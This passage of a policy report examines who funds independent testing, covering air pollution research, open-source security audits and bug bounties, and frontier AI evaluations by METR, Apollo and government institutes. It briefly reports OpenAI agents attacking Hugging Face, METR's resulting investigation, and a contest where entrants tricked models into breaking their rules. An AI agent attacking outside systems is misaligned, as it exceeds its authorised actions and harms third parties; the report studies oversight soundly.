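| Income in the year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for research on energy | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |

The EPA still gave more than industry did if we include the energy contracts, which paid for research on oil and gas production. But its support for the main programme had roughly halved. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received in fiscal 2025, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million, from $10.6 million two years earlier.

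In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new five-year, $15 million grant, according to HigherGov. That averages $3 million a year, so if companies keep giving what they gave in 2025, they will supply nearly two-thirds of the combined funding from HEI's two main sponsors for this work. The EPA was breaking up its Office of Research and Development at the time, as E&E News reported in *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*. HEI lists that office among its sponsors, but the new money came from the EPA's air office.

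The grant gives HEI some security through 2030. But if industry provided a larger share of its funding, critics could more easily dismiss findings that suit carmakers, and HEI would lose more of its funding if the companies stopped paying. Carmakers contribute voluntarily, unlike the drug companies that pay Italy's levy.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

| | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the tester and the question | Who controls publication | Does the tester's pay depend on the result? |
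|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | The plant | The plant chose the auditor; the audit rules set the measurements | Reports went to the plant and the board | In effect, since a plant could pay for a favourable report |
| The experiment | Research funders, through a central pool | A lottery chose the auditor; the measurements stayed the same | Reports went to the plant and the board; the economists published overall results | Only on accuracy, and only in the second year |
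| Gujarat after 2015 | The plant, at a fixed fee | A lottery run by the board's software | Plants file reports with the board | No, but by 2019 there was still no bonus or back-check to reward accuracy |
| HEI | Mainly the EPA and vehicle makers | Outside scientists choose the studies, within a plan that sponsors help to shape | HEI, which publishes each study with a commentary | No |

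## Shared software: donations, public money and bug bounties

Most software contains code that its seller did not write. Programmers publish open-source code for anyone to read, use and change without paying, and companies build it into everything from phones to bank servers. The people who maintain the code, checking changes and fixing faults, are often volunteers. A security check on such widely used code is close to a textbook public good.

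### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could leak passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. About two-thirds of active websites ran on server software that used OpenSSL, but far fewer had the faulty feature switched on. The monitoring firm Netcraft counted about half a million.

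Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, wrote in a post that Zeus News reproduced that the project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue worked out that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code. Marquess reported that about 200 people donated a total of $9,000 in the week after Heartbleed. He wanted at least six people working full time on OpenSSL, which then had one.

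OpenSSL also sold consulting at $250 an hour, but most customers wanted a particular feature and did not pay for general upkeep. The US Defense Department had spent substantial sums on having OpenSSL certified to a government standard. Buyers needed the certificate, but Marquess said the process did nothing for the software's overall quality. Yet OpenSSL had never had a security audit, according to Portside.

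Money alone would not have fixed this quickly. About $100,000 of signed contracts were waiting because the few qualified developers were all busy.

### What companies and governments paid afterwards

Thirteen companies paid into the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a pooled fund at the Linux Foundation that began with pledges of $3.9 million. Seven of them (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon) each agreed to give $300,000 over three years, according to LXer. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of its code, and supported other neglected projects, such as the software that synchronizes computers' clocks.

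The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took over this work in 2020. In December 2021 a severe flaw appeared in Log4j, another library that volunteers maintained and thousands of companies used. OpenSSF responded with a two-year plan that would cost about $150 million, and companies initially pledged $30 million. Its sister project Alpha-Omega, which Microsoft and Google started with $5 million, gives grants to important projects and has paid for audits, including an audit of two components of the FreeBSD operating system.

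Germany has funded shared software with taxpayers' money through its Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022 and is now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency. By late 2024, the fund had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects. FreeBSD received €686,400. Much of the money pays for maintenance, which donors tend to neglect because it produces nothing new to announce.

The agency has also paid for audits. One covered the most critical parts of PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. The auditors reported 27 findings in 2025, 17 of which affected security. In October 2026 many websites went down because of another flaw in PHP. Quintin (2026) called for companies to contribute both money and staff to such projects in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*. Quintin also noted that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers. An audit of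 part of a program cannot show that the whole program is safe, and the code keeps changing after the audit.

These sums are a great improvement on $2,000 a year, but the larger promises came after disasters.

### A catalogue that depended on one contract

Security teams also share a catalogue of publicly known software flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each flaw a number, so a researcher, a software maker and a hospital's security team can tell they are discussing the same one. The non-profit MITRE Corporation has run the programme since 1999 with US government money, which now comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

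In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire. The existing catalogue would stay online, but MITRE would add no new entries after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Hours before the deadline, CISA extended the contract for 11 months.

Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* puts the CVE contract at $40 million, a small sum for a catalogue that security teams use worldwide. While the US government was paying, users had no reason to build a second source of funding. After the funding scare, supporters set up a CVE Foundation that could take over, and the European Union launched its own database. These backups make a sudden shutdown less dangerous, but the catalogue is less useful if different bodies give the same flaw different numbers.

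The immediate danger passed when CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and the programme now appears to be a protected item in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). However, even members of the programme's board have not seen the full terms, and the programme still depends on one government. Congress has considered writing it into law, but officials worry that rigid rules could stop it adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

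### How bug bounties work

A bug bounty is a prize for reporting a security flaw. The company or project that offers it decides which software is covered and how much it pays for each kind of flaw. Anyone who follows the rules can search. The payer checks each report and normally rewards only the first person to report each real flaw. Google paid nearly $12 million to 660 researchers in 2024.

Bounties are good at finding unexpected flaws because hundreds of people with different skills can look for them, and the payer does not have to guess who will succeed. They can also be very cheap. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, paid about $100,000 over nearly seven years for 87 confirmed flaws.

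Bug bounties are much worse at showing that software is safe. Suppose a researcher whose time is worth $10,000 a month could spend a month examining a well-tested library, with a 5% chance of finding a flaw that earns $20,000. The expected reward is only $1,000, so the researcher would do better to work on something else. The bounty would have to be $200,000 just to cover the researcher's time. An auditor would be paid the $10,000 whether or not they found a flaw, and would report which parts had passed. The extra market protection for children's drug trials likewise rewarded companies for finishing a study, whatever it found.

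Bounties also don't pay for the dull work that prevents flaws, such as updating old code, writing tests and reviewing changes. The Google engineer who found Heartbleed already had a salary, and received $15,000 from a bounty fund that technology companies supported. At its usual rate of donations, OpenSSL would have needed more than seven years to raise that much.

AI has worsened the economics of bug bounties by making reports almost free to write. Suppose a report costs $1 to produce and has a 1-in-200 chance of winning $500. The sender's expected profit is $1.50, but if maintainers need an hour to check each report, they spend an average of 200 hours for every real flaw. In January 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, permanently ended the project's bounty because of a flood of poor AI-written reports, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI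 Era* (Poireault, 2026).

### A government prize that included repair

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, that paid for fixing flaws as well as finding them. It ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven small businesses received $1 million each to take part, and seven finalists received $2 million each. In August 2025 Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million, Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori won $1.5 million.

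DARPA had planted flaws in real programs, so it knew what the systems ought to find. In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. A task cost about $152 on average. DARPA gave more points for a working patch than for finding a flaw, and required the finalists to release their systems for anyone to use.

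The contest could be scored fairly because the flaws were known, a little like checking pollution auditors' work with back-checks. But the contest paid for building tools, and a software project still needs someone to run them, judge the patches and take responsibility for the result.

### Project Glasswing: cheap discovery at scale

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for this programme, Project Glasswing. It also gave $2.5 million in cash to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The credits were in-kind (non-cash) support with a face value of up to 25 times the cash donations, though they presumably cost Anthropic less than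 their face value to provide.

Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself. The table combines figures from its *Project Glasswing* update and public dashboard in May, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted at the time, with the November dashboard from Anthropic (2026):

| Open-source flaws, running totals | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
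|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck gave a harsher review. He counted 217 fixed flaws and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an Infosecurity Magazine report (Poireault, 2026). He took the 217 from the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's figure of 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to the flaw report, according to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

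The difference matters most for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 more fixes between early September and early November. Over the same period, Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 from the 421 recorded in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so repairs had not stalled. At that rate, patching everything already reported would still take more than three years, though many of the reports will turn out not to need a patch.

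The share of reports judged correct depends on who checks them. Anthropic engaged outside security firms to review 6,376 findings and says that 94.2% were real flaws. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer would not bother to fix. It excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, often at their request, without the same check. VulnCheck examined 34 recent reports to curl, of which curl's maintainers had rejected 19, rated six as minor and not yet decided on nine. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most severe categories, while maintainers put 51.3% in them.

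Anthropic sells the model, so it benefits from impressive totals. VulnCheck sells data about flaws and, as Cornelißen points out, ended its review with an advertisement for its own products. VulnCheck's count also leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own software.

### Who pays for the repairs

Those partners have done much better. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used a less capable Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need volunteers. A company has staff to fix flaws in its own product, and it can lose customers if it leaves them unfixed.

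Volunteers have neither the staff nor the revenue to handle so many reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Poireault reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, and Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, complained that several researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. If each of the 5,087 reports took a day to deal with, at $800 a day, the work would cost about $4.1 million, slightly more than all the cash Anthropic gave at the start.

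AI can write patches too, but someone has to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two mid-2026 models to repair six flaws and found a low success rate. The models often blocked one route to an attack and left others open, or changed how the program behaved. The flaws were chosen for being hard, so the result is not a fair guide to routine repairs. Later models may also do better.

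In March 2026, OpenSSF (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Google DeepMind, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, partly to help maintainers handle AI-generated reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, warned in Pulse 2.0's *Linux Foundation* that grants alone would not solve the problem. A coalition called Athena removes duplicate reports and prepares patches before contacting maintainers. By June it had produced more than 2,000 patches from over 20,000 findings, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

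Paying to find flaws without paying to repair them can make users less safe. Finders usually publish a flaw after 90 days to press the maintainer to fix it, and attackers can then read about it. Keeping it secret for longer is also risky, because anyone with a similar model may find it. Funders therefore have to budget for repairs before they pay for the search.

### Payers, searchers and disclosure

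| | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the tester and the question | Who controls publication | Does the tester's pay depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled company funds | Mostly technology companies | The fund picks the projects and agrees the work with them | The project and the fund, usually after repair | No |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | German taxpayers | The agency, with the project | The project, usually after repair | No |
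| CVE catalogue | US taxpayers, through one contract | Researchers and software makers submit flaws; MITRE and its partners number them | MITRE and its partners; anyone can read the catalogue | No |
| Bug bounties | The software's owner or a pooled fund | The payer sets the scope; anyone may search | Usually the payer, at least until repair | Yes, only a confirmed flaw earns money |
| DARPA's challenge | US taxpayers | DARPA set the tasks; teams applied to compete | DARPA, which made finalists release their systems | Yes, on flaws found and repaired |
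| Glasswing's open-source scans | Anthropic | Anthropic chooses most of the software and the firms that check findings | Anthropic, after giving maintainers time to respond | Anthropic publishes no pay terms for the firms, but gains from a high share of valid findings |

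## Who pays for frontier AI evaluation in 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run and pay for most evaluations of those models themselves. Third-party evaluators are separate organisations that test the models or check the developers' safety claims. They rely on donations, public money, fees and free use of the models they test. Anyone can pay to use a model once it is on sale, but a tester needs the developer's permission to examine a model before its release or to read the developer's internal records.

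### What an evaluation costs

The simplest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks. The models worked as agents, taking many steps and using tools such as a web browser. The 21,730 attempts cost an average of a little under $2 each.

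The leaderboard ran each benchmark only once, which is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is. On one customer service test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Some benchmarks are expensive to run even once. Testing whether a model can reproduce 20 research papers costs about $9,500, so comparing six models with three runs each costs more than $150,000. Researchers can shrink a traditional question-and-answer test to a hundredth of its size and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but for agent tests the saving is at most a factor of about 3.5.

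The cost also depends on how long the tester lets a model work, because developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave models much larger token allowances than usual. About 8% of its hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could usually complete tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours; raising the limit to 50 million increased that to about 14 hours.

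At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses its whole allowance costs $12.50 under the lower limit and $250 under the higher one. For 100 tasks with eight such attempts each, the total is $10,000 or $200,000. A tester who chooses the lower limit to save $190,000 will tend to understate the model's capabilities, which is more dangerous than overstating them.

Waiting would make the test cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of three to 18. So a $320,000 test might cost $32,000 to $64,000 a year later. But by then everyone else, including people who want to misuse the capability, could use it at the same discount. Cottier (2025) made this argument in *Rising Cost of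 Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* and estimated that thorough, timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

Expert staff are the other large expense. On its *Careers* page, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests AI agents, advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies. AI hasn't removed the need for them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

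The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes audits of AI companies, gives some idea of the cost. AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and its other costs for two years, or about $460,000 per staff member per year (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

To test whether a model would help a beginner do something dangerous, researchers give one randomly chosen group an AI model and the internet, and another group the internet alone. A benchmark cannot show this because the answer also depends on the beginner. OpenAI paid for such a trial, published in 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a longer one, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory over eight weeks. Organisers seldom publish the cost, but they have to pay for supervision and laboratory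 space, and they usually pay the participants. If a trial costs $10,000 per participant, which is a guess, one with 153 people would cost about $1.5 million.

### Most published tests are the developer's own

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. It traced 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally. The rest came from a small group of outside organisations that recur across developers, and some of them had taken money from developers they helped to evaluate.

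The 68% is only a rough guide to who produces the evidence, because a three-month inspection counts the same as a benchmark that took an afternoon. Developers also choose what to cite, so a critical study of a model already on sale may never appear in a system card.

Outsiders who are allowed to evaluate a model often have limited access to it and little information or time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, all working with developers that take part voluntarily.

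Voluntary participation is uneven. METR's *Updates* page lists eight reviews or tests between March and early November 2026, each covering a single company's models or safeguards. Six concern Anthropic and two concern OpenAI. These companies may care most about outside scrutiny, or they may have the least to fear from it. This pattern would also fit the invented example in the first section, where free testing attracts the makers that expect to pass.

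### Fees, grants and public money

Some developers pay outside evaluators a fee. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks for the market value of its work, because a healthy evaluation industry requires fair pay for evaluators. Apollo turns down work whose pay depends on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from companies it tests. It also bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but Apollo still needs repeat business from the companies it evaluates, as SOC 2 auditors do even though their fees are also fixed.

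Philanthropy pays for much of the rest. The largest donor is probably Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which in 2025 invited proposals for evaluation research and expected to give $200,000 to $5 million to each. A single organisation can depend heavily on it. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI trends and builds benchmarks, lists on its *Funders* page $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and about $47.8 million since 2022. That total is roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Epoch also has contracts with AI companies but does not disclose their value.

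Governments run their own tests and buy some from others:

- AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. It tests models before and after release, but developers give it early access by agreement, because it has no legal power to demand it. It also supports other evaluators, including METR.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements too. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British sum.
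- The European Union's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for technical help with AI safety. METR says that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the office to help assess the risk of humans losing control of AI.

Developers have pooled a little money as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced its AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. An outside body managed the grants until the forum took over in 2025. Because the money is pooled, no grantee depends on one developer, but the developers' own association now hands it out. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropic support is too unpredictable for a large evaluation industry, and that the forum should start a bigger common fund for assessments.

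Prize contests are a cheap way to pay for red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In a 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with backing from AISI and several developers, entrants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI models into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800, or about 10 cents an attempt, not counting the cost of running the models. The same year, OpenAI offered $500,000 for flaws in a model it had released for anyone to download. Like bug bounties, these contests can show that safeguards fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use.

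### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Unlike Apollo, METR has never accepted payment from an AI company. According to its *Why donate?* page, it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Even with these limits, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and donors who give through The Audacious Project, an initiative linked to TED.

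METR does accept in-kind support from developers, mainly free tokens. An inquiry it carried out at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much this can be worth. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the company invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

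- Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, over three visits. METR charged no fee.
- OpenAI supplied free credits for its models, of which the team used about $400,000 worth.
- OpenAI set the range of dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add.
- The team did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.
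- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to describe the general scope and terms.

At AVERI's rate, three people's time for six days costs around $36,000, so the credits were worth more than ten times the labour on site. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens is not independent, because tokens are the main thing these companies sell. He has a point about the credits' value, but METR cannot pay salaries with them, and they presumably cost OpenAI less than the list price, so losing them would not threaten METR's survival the way losing a big client might threaten an auditor's.

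The credits matter more because they let the team give much of the reading to an OpenAI model, one of those involved in the incident. Three people could not read over a thousand very long records themselves. $71 million could have paid for the tokens many times over, but not for access to the records, which only OpenAI could grant.

METR wrote that it knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions. An evaluator that takes no fee can still worry about being invited back, much as a paid auditor worries about keeping a client.

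The arrangement also had strengths. OpenAI first provided about 285 records that its own staff had selected. After METR pointed out the gaps in draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice, and on the last visit it provided another set of 1,196 records, some of which were also in the first. METR says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. However, OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

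Critics objected to the investigators as well as the terms. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the narrow charge, but an outside reader of the report might still have wanted to know about the connection.

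### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's next big assignment was longer and aimed to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At AVERI's rate, their time would have cost about $250,000. Anthropic again paid no fee and supplied free tokens.

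METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

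Redacting research secrets is reasonable because a developer would not show them to an evaluator if they would then reach its rivals, and faster rivals could make AI more dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had negotiated the right to disclose whether redactions affected them. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. They still have to take the central estimate largely on trust, like the critics of the Harvard air pollution study who never saw the participants' records.

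The assessment produced something that Anthropic's own publications had not. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company was less sure and called it plausible that the true figure was above two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR would have had no reason to publish this if it existed only to reassure the public.

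### FrontierMath: a benchmark that its buyer could see

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned it, but Epoch did not say so publicly until late December, just after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that it was holding back a separate set of problems as a check. Epoch admitted it should have been more open, and blamed its contract for the late disclosure.

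The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had reported a higher score, but it had tested an earlier version, had probably let it work for longer and had used a somewhat different set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers, but the arrangement made the suspicion reasonable. Testing on problems OpenAI had never seen would have settled the question quickly.

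FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than danger, but a developer could commission a safety benchmark in the same way. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing companies' sponsorship and data access, and considers whether it would have full editorial independence before accepting a project. It still works for OpenAI, which engaged it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data and build a tool for checking solutions to open problems.

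### Will customers, insurers and investors pay?

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, thinks market pressure could make developers hire auditors even if no law requires it. According to Kahn, Brundage expects this pressure to come from large business customers, insurers and investors. If he is right, the funding shortage may resolve itself as the industry grows.

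Customers are the most plausible source of funding, because they already demand security audits from software companies. But a bank that buys an AI model mostly wants to know whether it will make mistakes or leak the bank's data. The bank loses little if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Customers will therefore probably pay for tests of reliability and privacy, and much less for tests of what a criminal could do with the model.

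Insurers have started to take part. The AI Underwriting Company, which specialises in insuring AI, writes its own safety standards and has donated to AVERI. Insurers were good funders of crash tests because they paid for millions of crashes, but they have much less reason to fund evaluations when the worst harm is rare and far larger than the policy. If a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year, a $5 million evaluation that halved that chance would save society $25 million a year on average. An insurer whose policy paid out at most $500 million would save only $250,000, so it would not buy the evaluation. It could also protect itself more cheaply by excluding AI from its policies, which several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to do in 2025.

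In January, Kahn suggested that shareholders could sue a listed AI company without safety auditors if something went wrong. Anthropic's subsequent public offering, which Newsroom America calls a blockbuster, was the first real test of whether investors would demand safety evidence. It came in the same season that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, and investors evidently did not insist on publication. They might even have preferred secrecy, since the redacted material could have helped competitors. Shareholders may become more demanding, but perhaps only after an accident, as the companies that used OpenSSL did.

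AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal when it launched, mostly from philanthropists. The AI Underwriting Company was the only insurer among the funders it named. A commentary in Fortune (2026) disagrees with Brundage and welcomes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, because it would create a market for independent checks. The commentary's view seems closer to the evidence so far. Customers, insurers and investors may pay to learn about risks they bear themselves, but these do not include most of the risks that make frontier models worrying.

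### Does philanthropic money bring its own slant?

Many donors who fund AI evaluation belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried that AI could cause human extinction. Critics object to this funding on two opposing grounds.

One criticism is that the evaluators are too close to the companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. Bak-Coleman found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell had the same links to the groups checking their pollution.

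Gyges reports that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. METR does not list Coefficient Giving among its main supporters, but $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that he cannot prove it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

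Critics also charge that donors who fear catastrophe will pay for alarming results. Curi reports that some evaluators have been attacked in Washington for their links with effective altruism, and that some White House officials also consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. METR can add that its donors are varied and that its published findings don't clearly support either charge. In November it said publicly that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low and that the company's research was accelerating more than its August report had suggested. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that third-party evaluators have also proposed minimum conditions for their work, covering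 access to models, pay that depends on results, and when staff should step aside.

This is a fair defence against the claim that donors pay for particular conclusions, for which neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges offers direct evidence. It is a weaker defence against the concern that donors influence which questions get studied. METR exists to study whether humans could lose control of AI, and its donors presumably give because they worry about that. A donor who cares mainly about extinction has less reason to fund a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, however honest the researchers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found the funding more concentrated among a few recurring sources than chance would explain, and argues for a wider range of funders.

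Bak-Coleman's point about appearances also still holds after the reply. METR defines a conflict of interest as something that would make a reasonable outsider who knew all the details trust the assessment materially less. Many such outsiders would trust it less given the marriages, shared offices and investments, even if every finding were correct. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments fund evaluation as a public good and protect it by law from developers' interests. Public money would remove the link to Anthropic's investors, but it would give politicians more say over what gets tested.

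### Who pays, who asks and who can redact

| | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the tester and the question | Who controls publication | Does the tester's pay depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal tests | The developer | The developer | The developer | Salaries do not, but staff often own shares in the company |
| Apollo's contracts | The developer, generally at market rates | The developer hires Apollo and they agree the work | Set by the contract; Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its findings | No, but Apollo may want the next contract |
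| METR's company assessments | Donors, with free credits from the developer | The developer lets METR in and they agree the questions | METR writes the report; the developer can redact it | No, but a harsh report could cost METR its access |
| AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | The institute, if the developer agrees to early access | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | No |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI commissioned the original set | OpenAI chose Epoch; Epoch and its mathematicians wrote the problems | Epoch and OpenAI each published their own scores | No, but Epoch has since had more work from OpenAI |
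| Red-teaming contests | Developers and governments | The organisers set the targets; outsiders can enter | The organisers and sponsors | Yes, successful attacks win prizes |

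## Laws and proposals to fund AI evaluation

California, Illinois and New York now have laws about outside checks on frontier AI developers. California will approve evaluators, Illinois will make the largest developers hire an auditor, and New York will charge them for a new oversight office. None of these laws sets aside money to test a model. Two published proposals would raise money for testing from developers, and the European Union already spends some public money on it.

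### California: approved evaluators that nobody has to hire

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs). By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for removing one that has a conflict of interest or misrepresents its work.

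Under the final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organization (IVO) may charge the company it assesses market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. SOC 2 auditors and Apollo already work under the same rule, but an assessor could still favor a company in the hope of repeat business.

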